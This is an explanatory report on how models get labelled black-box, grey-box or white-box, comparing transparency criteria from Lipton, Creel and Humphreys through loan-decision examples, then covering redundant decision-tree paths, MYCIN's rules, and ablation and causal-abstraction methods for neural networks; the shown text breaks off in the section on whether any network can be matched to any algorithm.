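# Classifying models as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and whether interpretability survives scaling

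## What the three labels mean and where they come from

The labels black box, grey box and white box describe how much of a model's working, from input to output, a person can inspect and follow. A model here is a set of rules or equations that turns inputs into outputs, either to predict something or to represent a real system. A model is a black box if people know only its inputs and outputs, a white box if they can also inspect and follow the steps in between, and a grey box if they can follow only some of those steps. Engineers, ecologists and machine-learning researchers all use these labels, but they do not all mean the same thing by them.

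Suppose someone plants a single shoot of lawn grass in an empty plot and asks how the population will grow. The textbook answer is the Verhulst equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of shoots, r is the rate at which they multiply when space is plentiful, and K is the number the plot can hold. The solution is an S-shaped curve: slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off near K. It gives a population for any date. But no individual shoot appears anywhere in the equation, so nobody can use it to find out which shoot took which patch of soil. Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2015), in *A white-box model of S-shaped … population growth*, class it as a black box for that reason.

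Silvertown and colleagues published a more detailed model in 1992. It places five competing species on neighbouring sites of a grid, and each species invades its neighbours' sites at a rate measured in experiments. The model shows where the species meet, but the rate doesn't explain why one of them wins. Kalmykov and Kalmykov call this model grey. Their own model is a cellular automaton, a grid in which all sites change state together by fixed rules, without chance. A site is free, holds one living shoot, or is regenerating after a shoot has died. At each step, a living shoot dies and its site starts to regenerate, while a free or regenerated site gains a shoot if at least one neighbouring site holds a living one. On a grid of 25 by 25 sites, these rules also produce an S-shaped curve. Anyone can stop the run and check why a given site is occupied, so this model is the white box, which Kalmykov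 and Kalmykov compare to a mechanical watch in a transparent case.

A parameter is a number that stays fixed while the model runs, such as r or K in the same example. An intervention means changing one value, inside the model or at its input, and observing what changes in the output. Beck (1981), in *Hard or Soft Environmental Systems?*, calls the equivalent for real systems a "planned experiment", in which the investigator varies the chosen causes, holds everything else constant and records the response. Beck thought such experiments virtually impossible on the ecology of a lake or a stream, but they are easy to run on a computer model.

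A causal step is a step in a computation whose value, if changed by intervention, would change what follows. A trace is the ordered list of causal steps that leads from one input to one output. For example, if the white-box grass starts with one shoot on a grid where every site has six neighbours, the six neighbouring sites hold shoots after one step, and the site two places to the east holds one after two steps. If we empty the site one place to the east after the first step, the far site stays bare at the second step, because no other living shoot touches it. Emptying the site to the west instead doesn't affect the far site. The trace of the far shoot therefore runs from the starting shoot through its eastern neighbour and does not include the western one.

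### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

The rules of the grass model came from its authors' knowledge of grass. In machine learning, a program sets the parameters from examples. This is called training. For example, a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past loans.

A linear model multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results:

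score = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × years in current job

The weights and the constant b are the parameters. One extra pound of income changes the score by w₁ whatever the other inputs are, so a clerk could work out the score and the reason for it on paper.

A decision tree is a branching series of tests. The first might be whether an applicant earns less than 30,000 a year, and the next, for those who do, whether they missed a payment last year. Each answer leads down a branch until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the decision. Every path from top to bottom can be read on its own as a rule, such as "if income is below 30,000 and the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse."

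A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to bring the final output closer to the right answers in the records. Anyone who has the weights can print every number in the calculation, but it is hard to say what the numbers mean, because the units in the middle layers are unlabelled and each may combine income, debt and all the other inputs.

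Language models are also neural networks, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a long list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes how much of each earlier token's list to mix into the current one, and a small ordinary network then transforms each list separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The largest models have many billions of weights.

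In *Towards eXplicitly eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2024) criticize neural networks and want cellular automata to supervise them. Even so, they grant that transformers are somewhat more explainable than older networks, because attention lets a person see which inputs fed each part of the output. That seems right, but attention shows only where information came from, not what the later layers did with it.

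### From electrical apparatus to machine learning

The historian Peter Galison traces the popularity of the term "black box" to wartime radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where amplifiers and filters sat in black-speckled cases. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* described a "Black Box theory" for systems that an observer can reach only in part. Wiener defined both "black box" and "white box" in a footnote to the preface of the second edition of *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in 1961, though some writers, such as Kalmykov and Kalmykov, credit the terms to the 1948 edition. He called them "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage".

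For Wiener, a black box was a piece of electrical apparatus that performs a definite operation on an incoming voltage, but whose structure the engineer need not know. A white box was an electrical network built to a known plan to produce a chosen input-output relation. Wiener wanted to use white boxes to imitate black ones. The engineer feeds the same random noise into the black box and a set of white boxes, each of which computes one term of a mathematical series. The engineer multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the product over time to get the coefficient of that term. The engineer then adds the white boxes' outputs in these proportions, and the assembly behaves like the black box, "even though its internal structure may be vastly different". Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many internal structures can give an electrical network the same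 external behaviour, so the engineer cannot work out what is in the original even from a perfect imitation.

The engineer Walter Karplus turned the black-box and white-box labels into a scale. Beck credits him with a spectrum, published in 1976, that runs from white-box models of electrical circuits to black-box models of social and economic systems, with models of water quality in the dark grey range. Karplus (1977), in *The spectrum of mathematical modeling and systems simulation*, explained that a model's position depends on how much of it the modeller deduces from basic laws and knowledge of the system's internal structure, and how much the modeller infers from measured inputs and outputs. He held that a model's validity depends critically on the deductive share. In this scheme, a model's colour describes how it was built, regardless of how hard it is to read.

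Modelling textbooks kept the scale. Velten's *Principles of Mathematical Modeling* (2009) places psychological and social systems at the black end, where models give more or less reliable predictions from data, and mechanical systems and circuits at the white end, where engineers can design and test a device on a computer before building it.

Researchers in the 1990s called neural networks black boxes for two different reasons. Control engineers used the term as a neutral technical description. *Nonlinear Black-Box Modeling in System-Identification* (Sjoberg et al., 1995) defines a black-box structure as one prepared to describe almost any nonlinear behaviour, and lists neural networks among the examples. Engineers choose such a flexible structure because it doesn't commit them to any particular physics. People who wanted networks to give reasons for their decisions used the term as a criticism.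 Baron (1994), in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that networks appear as black boxes because nobody can explain their decisions. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, counted this among the major criticisms of the field and offered an interpretation meant to end it. Kolman and Margaliot (2005) later asked the opposite question in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*

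In machine learning, the critical sense of "black box" became the standard one. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, and finds that the literature recognises only a small set of models as interpretable: decision trees, rules and linear models. *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (Yue, 2024) gives the classification that a newcomer to the field is likely to meet: decision trees and linear regression are white-box, deep neural networks and large language models are black-box, and combinations of white-box and black-box models are grey-box.

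### Three senses of the words

Velten puts regression, the fitting of a line or curve to data, at the black-box end of the scale, while Yue lists linear regression as a white box. Both are right because they use the labels to answer different questions.

Velten asks whether a model shows the mechanism of the real system it represents. In his example, an engineer pulls on a spring with various forces x, measures the elongations y and fits a straight line to the data. The line predicts well for that spring, but its coefficients are just numbers. Hooke's law, x = k·y, is also a straight line, but its parameter k is the stiffness of the spring. If the engineer mounts a second identical spring beside the first, Hooke's law gives the new relation, x = 2k·y, whereas the engineer would have to repeat the measurements to fit a new line. An engineer who wants a spring that stretches more easily also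 knows from Hooke's law to buy one with a smaller k. With only the fitted line, the engineer would have to try one spring after another.

Yue asks whether a person can follow the model's own computation. The fitted line does as well on this test as Hooke's law, since a person can work out either with a pencil in a few seconds. The Verhulst equation also passes, so it is white-box by this test even though it is black-box as an explanation of how grass grows.

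Conversely, a white-box model may be hard to understand. Systems Forecasting's *When is a model a black box?* (2015), an essay by a mathematical modeller, describes models of a growing tumour that include individual cells, their growth, their interactions, their oxygen supply and their response to drugs. Every part of such a model stands for something in the body, so it is white in Velten's sense, but a run with a great many cells may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Beck had already seen this problem in lake and stream models, where analysts were asking for smaller models partly because they could not readily make sense of the output of large ones. He doubted that being able to build a large simulation necessarily improves anyone's understanding of the system.

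In a third use, the labels describe whether outsiders have access to a model's code and weights. COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, is a trade secret of the company Northpointe. Guidotti and colleagues recount how journalists at ProPublica found that it rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not. Outsiders could count these errors without seeing the formula, which would be hidden even if it were a simple sum of six terms. By contrast, a language model whose developer publishes all the weights is open to everyone but still unreadable. Some definitions in the literature combine secrecy and complexity. One that Yue takes from Affenzeller and colleagues calls a model black if its workings are "either concealed or too complex to be analyzed". Publishing a model ends the concealment but does not make the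 model easier to understand.

From here on, this report uses the labels in the first two senses only, mechanism and computation. The mechanism sense requires a real system for the model to represent, as the equations of a spring or a lawn do. It applies less well to a language model, which continues texts, because it is hard to name a mechanism in the world that the model's layers should represent. Arguments about whether a language model is a black box are therefore nearly always about the computation sense.

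### Transparency, interpretability and post-hoc explanation

People often use three other words in place of "white", but the words have different meanings. One is "transparent", which describes a model whose workings people can see and follow without a separate explanation. Zachary Lipton's criteria, such as simulatability, divide transparency into parts that an examiner can check.

Interpretability is how well a given person can understand how a model works, from the model itself or with tools. Guidotti and colleagues say it depends partly on the person's expertise and available time. For example, someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer with a week to decide may prefer a longer and more complete one. They also distinguish global interpretability, which means understanding the whole logic of a model, from local interpretability, which means understanding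 only the reasons for a single decision. A large decision tree can easily be interpretable locally but not globally, because each decision follows one path that makes a short rule, while the full set of paths may run to hundreds.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. In a well-known case, such an explanation showed that a classifier for photographs of wolves and huskies labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. This is useful to know before relying on the classifier, but the explanation does not make the network transparent, since its layers are still as hard to follow.

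Much like Wiener's white boxes, many post-hoc methods fit a readable model to the behaviour of an unreadable one. The usual measure of success is fidelity, or how closely the readable model reproduces the other's outputs. Suppose a decision tree agrees with the bank's neural network on 95 loans out of 100. The tree may still have reached those 95 answers by different steps, which was Wiener's point about internal structure. For the other five loans, the tree explains a decision the network did not make.

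## Choosing what has to be transparent, and to whom

Labelling a model by whether a person can follow it requires first deciding who that person is and what they must follow. The programmer who maintains a bank's loan model may need to know which line of code produced a wrong score, while a refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several criteria for such cases, and two of them can give opposite labels to the same model.

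### Lipton: the whole, the parts and the training

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noted that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability requires that a person can take the whole model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. Experiments with human readers are one way to narrow that range. By this criterion, a model's size matters more than its type. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

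A deep tree may count as simulatable if a person has to follow only one path, but not if they have to follow all of them. If every path has 20 yes-or-no questions, there are 2²⁰ paths, or just over a million. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the total size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can state. A test such as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" qualifies, but an input that an engineer built by combining a dozen others may not, and an anonymous input certainly doesn't. Even a readable weight can mislead. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Presumably frail people are more likely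 both to get the vaccine and to catch flu, so if the inputs omit frailty, vaccination acts as a proxy for it.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that sets a model's parameters. For linear models, training can be proven to converge to a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee this for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee matters to a bank that retrains its model every night without human oversight, but it doesn't make the resulting weights any easier to read.

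### Creel: the algorithm, the code and the run

A model also has to run as a program on a machine, which adds more that people can fail to understand. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, defines functional transparency as knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Climate models often lack it because programmers have patched them with local fixes that work but have no basis in theory.

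Structural transparency means knowing how the code implements the algorithm. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages and compared the results, they found previously unknown coding errors. Run transparency means knowing the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope on a high-altitude balloon and corrupt the data, and reading the code would not reveal that error.

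A program can have any one of Creel's forms of transparency without the others. Creel argues that Lipton's simulatability is too weak if it requires working through only one path from input to output. The only path anyone can trace might be the failure case that immediately produces an error message, which would hardly make the model transparent. Since the possible inputs are infinite, predicting the model's behaviour requires a map of its parts and how they interact. This seems right for the programmer, but the refused applicant needs to follow only one path.

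Creel grants that such a map is of little use for a deep neural network, which has very many tiny, simple parts. An engineer could trace every unit's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each unit contributed. The network lacks functional transparency because people know the algorithm that trained it but not the procedure it learned.

### Humphreys: opaque to whom, and when

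*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment if they do not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to them if human nature makes it impossible for them ever to know them all. Humphreys held that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no one can examine and justify every element of the computation. Under the weaker definition, a model that is opaque to a clerk can become transparent to the same clerk after a training course.

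In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) restates the idea for people who have to act on an output, calling a process opaque if the decision-maker or responsible agent cannot survey its steps in a timely manner. Creel chooses a different audience and excludes opacity that comes from a user's lack of skill, so a linear model is not opaque just because a borrower never learned algebra. Humphreys would count the model as opaque, at least to that borrower.

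The weak point of Humphreys's definition is the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, sets out a dilemma. If the elements are large, such as the full solution of a climate model's equations for one date, there are few enough that a scientist can know the outcome of each, so the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek's repair, as Beisbart summarizes it, counts a process as opaque if people cannot check its correctness by hand. Beisbart finds this clearer but too narrow, and instead calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A definition by degree is useful for comparing a model with a larger version of itself.

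### One loan decision under each criterion

Suppose a bank is choosing between three models. The first is linear and has five inputs: income, debt, years in the current job, age of the oldest account and number of missed payments. The second is also linear but takes 5,000 plainly named entries from the bank's records, such as supermarket spending in a given week. The third is a neural network with the same five inputs as the first, one middle layer of four units, and one output. It has 24 weights and five constants.

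If a clerk takes ten seconds to multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a running total, the small linear model takes under a minute, the network about four minutes, and the large linear model nearly 14 hours. Suppose also that the bank has far more past loans than inputs and that no input is a linear combination of the others. Training a linear model then has a unique solution.

| Criterion | Linear, 5 inputs | Linear, 5,000 inputs | Small neural network |
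|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton: simulatability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lipton: decomposability | Yes | Yes, one input at a time | No, the middle units have no stated meaning |
| Lipton: algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | No, training may end at different weights |
| Creel: functional | Yes | Yes | No, nobody can state the learned rule |
| Creel: structural | Yes | Yes | Partly, the code is short but each unit's role is unclear |
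| Creel: run | If the bank keeps logs | If the bank keeps logs | If the bank keeps logs |
| Humphreys: transparent to a clerk during an appointment | Yes | No | Depends on which elements are relevant |

The small linear model passes every test, with a possible exception for the logs. By simulatability, the network is white-box and the large linear model is black-box, while decomposability reverses the two labels. The last cell is a small example of Beisbart's dilemma, since the clerk can check all the network's arithmetic during the appointment but may not know what the third middle unit responds to.

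A network that grows to 5,000 inputs and 1,000 middle units needs about five million multiplications. These would take the clerk 19 months without sleep, so the network is no longer simulatable. The linear model also lost simulatability when it grew, but it kept decomposability and functional transparency. It would have lost decomposability too if the bank had used engineered combinations of its records as the 5,000 inputs. Lipton reports that linear models often need such inputs to perform as well as deep networks.

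### Rudin's case for readable models, and Krishnan's doubts

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, wants banks, courts and hospitals to use models that people can read without a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model on every input. If it did, a bank could use the explanation to decide loans instead of the network. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong, just as the decision tree in the earlier example was wrong about five loans in 100.

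Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the inputs already mean something. One of her examples compares COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, with a short rule list that a program derived from criminal records in Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a strong argument for trying a small model before a large one, but it doesn't support linear models or rule lists as a class, because the class includes the 5,000-input model, which no clerk can work through. The argument is also weaker for text and images. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen call simple, understandable models laudable where people can develop them, but difficult to build for those kinds of data.

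The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a well-defined problem here at all. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical feature captures them. One confusion is between causes and justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper quotes an analogy in which tracing an input's path through a network is like asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired.

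Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified trust or freedom from discrimination, and can often get that in other ways. A bank can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups and inspecting its training data. Researchers rule out such solutions in advance when they treat interpretability as the problem. Krishnan does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

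In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply to the charge of vagueness with definitions. They discuss an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. Anyone could explain one of its classifications by listing every weight and every number in the image and deducing the output. In a larger network this explanation would be longer and harder to understand, but it would still be an explanation. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into a more understandable one. The distinction is helpful, and it also shows why "explainable" is a poor substitute for "white-box", since the full list of weights counts as an explanation even though no one can follow it.

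Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, considers Krishnan's alternatives goal by goal. He largely accepts that people can tackle discrimination by examining outcomes and data, though he sees no guarantee that they will catch every case. He is less convinced that the alternatives work for single decisions. A model that is right 95 times in 100 may still be wrong about a particular applicant. Software can flag that applicant as unusual, but it cannot tell whether the model handled the case sensibly. The same difficulty arises when a loan officer and a model reach different conclusions from the same facts. Two officers who disagreed would ask each other for reasons, and a list of the model's inputs is a poor substitute. Buijsman acknowledges that he has not shown that anyone must require explanations.

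Krishnan seems right that a demand for interpretability is too vague to act on if it doesn't define the term. Lipton had similarly argued that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. Such definitions can be useful, since once someone has picked a criterion from the table, it is fairly clear whether a model meets it.

### Picking a criterion for the purpose

What has to be transparent depends on who needs an explanation and what they will do with it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) builds a framework on the different explanations that different stakeholders require. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote) treats opacity in medical models as a problem only to the extent that it may undermine particular purposes, such as making sure that a model generalises.

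Creel's structural and run transparency are best suited to debugging. Google researchers generated pictures to show what an image classifier looked for in a dumbbell, and the pictures also showed arms. They suspected that the training images had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency, because it exposed a fault in the training data that nobody would have found by reading the code.

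Someone who contests a decision needs to follow a single path through the model and recognise the inputs along it. This requires decomposability and a short calculation for that one prediction, while the model's total size matters much less. Lipton adds that the explanation should present clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer some way to change the decision if those claims prove false. This openness can also help people game the model. The credit-scoring company FICO chose a form of linear model partly because people can interpret it, but borrowers can raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same as before, which doesn't improve their ability to repay.

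Scientists usually want functional transparency. Software at the Large Hadron Collider discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and some physicists worry that they would learn little about new physics from a neural network in that role. Sullivan, however, argues that a model's inner details matter less than outside evidence connecting the features it relies on to the phenomenon under study. A scientist with good evidence of that kind may be able to learn from a model that fails most of the criteria in the table.

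Safety assurance is more demanding, because the dangerous input may be one that nobody has tried. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. A doctor could spot this fault from a single readable weight, so decomposability helps. To rule out such faults altogether, an assessor would need Creel's map of the whole model. If the model retrains itself in use, the assessor would want algorithmic transparency as well.

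The law leaves much of the choice open. Creel reads the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, as allowing people affected by an automated decision to request an explanation of its basis. Lipton asked what form such an explanation should take, and how anyone could prove it correct rather than merely soothing. According to MINT Research (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute offer more practical guidance. Their *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020) lists six types of explanation, including the rationale for a decision, the data behind it and the people responsible for it. They tell organisations to choose among these based on the setting, the impact on the person, the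 kind of data, the urgency and the audience.

### When two assessors disagree

If two competent people examine the same model and one calls it white-box and the other black-box, they are most likely using different criteria. This can happen even when they use the same terms. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) borrows Lipton's three terms but defines algorithmic transparency as a user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output, whereas Lipton applied the term to the training procedure. For example, a loan formula might have five inputs and weights found by a trial-and-error search that might settle on different weights if run again. That formula is algorithmically transparent by the *Greybox XAI* definition but not by Lipton's.

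They also rank the terms, so that a model must be decomposable before it can count as simulatable. The small network in the table is simulatable by Lipton's test, because a clerk can finish the sums in four minutes, but not under this ranking, because nobody can say what its middle units mean and so it isn't decomposable. People continue to propose new definitions, including the one that the company Guide Labs uses for language models it builds to be inherently interpretable.

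When two assessors label the same model differently, they can quickly check whether they are applying different standards by each writing down the full criterion, the intended reader and the time that reader has. Both labels may be correct if these descriptions differ. If the descriptions match, one assessor has made a mistake about the model, and they can look for it.

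## Tracing an output back through causal steps

Two assessors who agree on a criterion but still label a model differently can trace a single output together. They list every step between the input and the output, change the value at each step to see whether the output changes, and ask what each value means. The model passes for that input if the list is complete and the assessors can say what each step that affected the output represents in the model's subject area, such as loans or patients. The second requirement is Lipton's decomposability, applied only to those steps.

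It is tempting to skip the interventions when the list is easy to read. That is a mistake, even with a decision tree.

### Three small models, with numbers

A bank uses a decision tree with two tests. The first grants the loan to anyone who earns at least 30,000 a year. The second grants it to anyone who earns less but missed no payments last year. An applicant who earns 25,000 and missed a payment is refused. Raising the income to 35,000 would reverse the decision, and so would removing the missed payment, so both steps are causal. Because both tests also have plain meanings, the applicant knows two ways to get the loan.

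The bank could instead use a linear model, with income and debt in thousands, and grant loans at 45 points or more:

score = 10 + 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in current job

An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and four years in the job scores 10 + 60 − 24 + 4 = 50 points and gets the loan. If the debt rises to 10, the score falls to 44 and the bank refuses. With no years in the job, the score is 46 and the bank still lends. The years are thus a causal step towards this applicant's score, but no possible number of them would have changed the decision. The assessors have to agree on whether they are tracing the score or the decision.

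The third model is a neural network with two neurons in its middle layer. Its input x₁ is 1 if the applicant earns at least 30,000 and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant missed no payments:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

An output of 1 means a loan and 0 means a refusal. For an applicant who meets both conditions, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 1. Setting h₁ to zero changes the output to −1, and setting h₂ to zero changes it to 2, so both neurons affect the output. h₁ counts the conditions the applicant meets, and h₂ corrects the double count when the applicant meets both. This network makes the same decision as the tree in all four possible cases.

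It passes because its weights are round numbers picked for the example. Training rarely produces such tidy weights, so a trained network usually fails because its steps have no clear meaning. A large network usually also fails because the list of steps is too long.

### Redundant tests in decision trees

An applicant who earns 25,000 and missed no payments has the input (0, 1). The tree's path for this applicant gives the rule "if income is below 30,000 and the applicant missed no payments, grant the loan". The low income didn't help the applicant, though a reader might infer from the rule that it did. The tree computes "x₁ or x₂", so x₂ = 1 is enough to grant the loan, and raising the income to 35,000 changes the path but not the decision. Income appears in the rule only because the tree tests it first.

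Changing one value at a time can also mislead. An applicant who earns 40,000 and missed no payments would still get the loan with a lower income or with a missed payment, but not with both. So the assessors also need to ask which values guarantee the output however the others vary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of inputs that gives this guarantee and would no longer give it if any input were removed. This applicant's income is enough on its own to meet that definition, and so is the lack of missed payments.

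To find such an explanation for a path, their program drops one input at a time and searches the tree for a route to a different decision. If it finds one, it puts the input back; otherwise, the input is redundant and stays out.

Izza and colleagues ran this check on trees that two programs had learned from public datasets. In trees from Interpretable AI, a program meant specifically to produce readable trees, an average of 32.1% of paths contained at least one redundant input. The average for the other program, ITI, was 46.9%. All 24 example trees they list from textbooks and other publications also had paths with redundant inputs. So did trees from programs that search for the smallest accurate tree. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe, has a path that includes five squares, although X's in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the prediction.

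Better training cannot always remove the problem. Izza and colleagues prove that any correct tree for "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" has a path that tests all m inputs when one would be enough. Deep trees can be much worse than the bank's. In a tree for thyroid data, Izza and colleagues found a path of length 40 for which five or six inputs were enough.

The order of the tests is also often arbitrary. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, show two trees for "x₁ and x₂" that test the inputs in opposite orders. A common measure of importance ranks the inputs differently in the two trees, even though the trees always give the same output. For the COMPAS data on reoffending, they counted an average of 12,785 trees with close to the best possible score, but only 2,135 of them differed in their predictions. They propose converting each tree into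 a minimal logical formula, which is the same for all equivalent trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a faster method for checking only whether two trees are equivalent. It compares pairs of paths, one from each tree, that end in different decisions. If some input could follow both paths in a pair, the trees are not equivalent.

Decision trees still seem to deserve the white-box label, although Izza and colleagues conclude that they should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A path with redundant conditions is still a true rule that anyone can follow, and removing those conditions from all the paths of an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average. But an organisation that gives people the raw path as the reason for a decision will often include conditions that made no difference.

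### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

Even a trace without redundant steps can leave out what a reader most needs to know. Stanford University researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics. The program applied if-then rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. MYCIN could do this in a limited way. When a physician asked why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules involved, which used ordinary medical terms.

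William Clancey joined the project in January 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that by April he had written an essay on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule was not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The reason is that the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth, but the program could apply the rule without that information. A physician does need it, for example to judge whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception. Another rule recommended carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, without mentioning that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

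*The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981; journal version 1983) identified knowledge missing from MYCIN's rules, including support, the facts that justify a rule, and strategy, the plan behind the order in which the program pursues its questions. The people who wrote the rules had used both kinds of knowledge but left them out. MYCIN was a white box as a computation, but it did not show the mechanism of the disease or the drug.

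Adding the reasons helps, but it doesn't make the rules correct. In the 1970s, Clancey thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was right. By 1993, he called it a "post-hoc design rationale", which lets later readers see why someone wrote the rule and makes the rule easier to improve.

### Ablation and causal abstraction

Nobody wrote the steps of a trained neural network, so there is no one to ask for the reasons behind them, as there was with MYCIN. Researchers have to work out what the steps do by experiment. The simplest experiment is ablation, which means fixing part of the network at a constant, often zero, and running the network again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "hard intervention" for any change in which a constant overrides whatever normally sets a value. Researchers use ablation to find circuits, the small parts of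 a network that are enough to perform one task.

Setting h₁ and h₂ to zero in the loan network was an ablation, and it shows two limits of the method. First, it put the network in a state that no applicant could produce, with h₁ at 0 and h₂ at 1, and the output of −1 was neither a loan nor a refusal. Second, it showed only that h₁ mattered, not what h₁ meant. We learned the meaning by reading the formula, which is not practical for a network with billions of weights.

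Causal abstraction tests a specific claim about what the network computes. The researcher proposes a short algorithm, maps groups of the network's internal values onto its steps, and checks the match by swapping values between two runs of the network.

Suppose someone claims that the first neuron of the loan network checks income, the second checks payments, and the network grants the loan if either check succeeds. This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, so comparing inputs with outputs can't show that the claim is false. We can test the claim by running the network on an applicant who has the income but missed a payment, (1, 0), and replacing h₁ with its value from a run on the opposite applicant, (0, 1). If the claim were true, both checks would now fail and the network would refuse the loan. But h₁ is 1 in both runs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still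 grants the loan, which shows that the claim is false. The counting account given earlier is consistent with this result, because both applicants meet exactly one condition.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general condition for an algorithm to count as an abstraction of a network. Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Every network is trivially an abstraction of itself, so a useful algorithm must also be simpler than the network. The condition also doesn't specify which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's values. To locate them, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition by Beckers and Halpern, which assigns each value its own group of the network's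 variables.

In real networks, a value is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of a layer's activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the share of swaps on held-out examples in which the outputs match.

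### Whether any network can match any algorithm

A rotation is a fairly simple map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require a simple one. Rotations do not seem able to isolate some of the information in networks, which is a reason to allow more complicated maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task.

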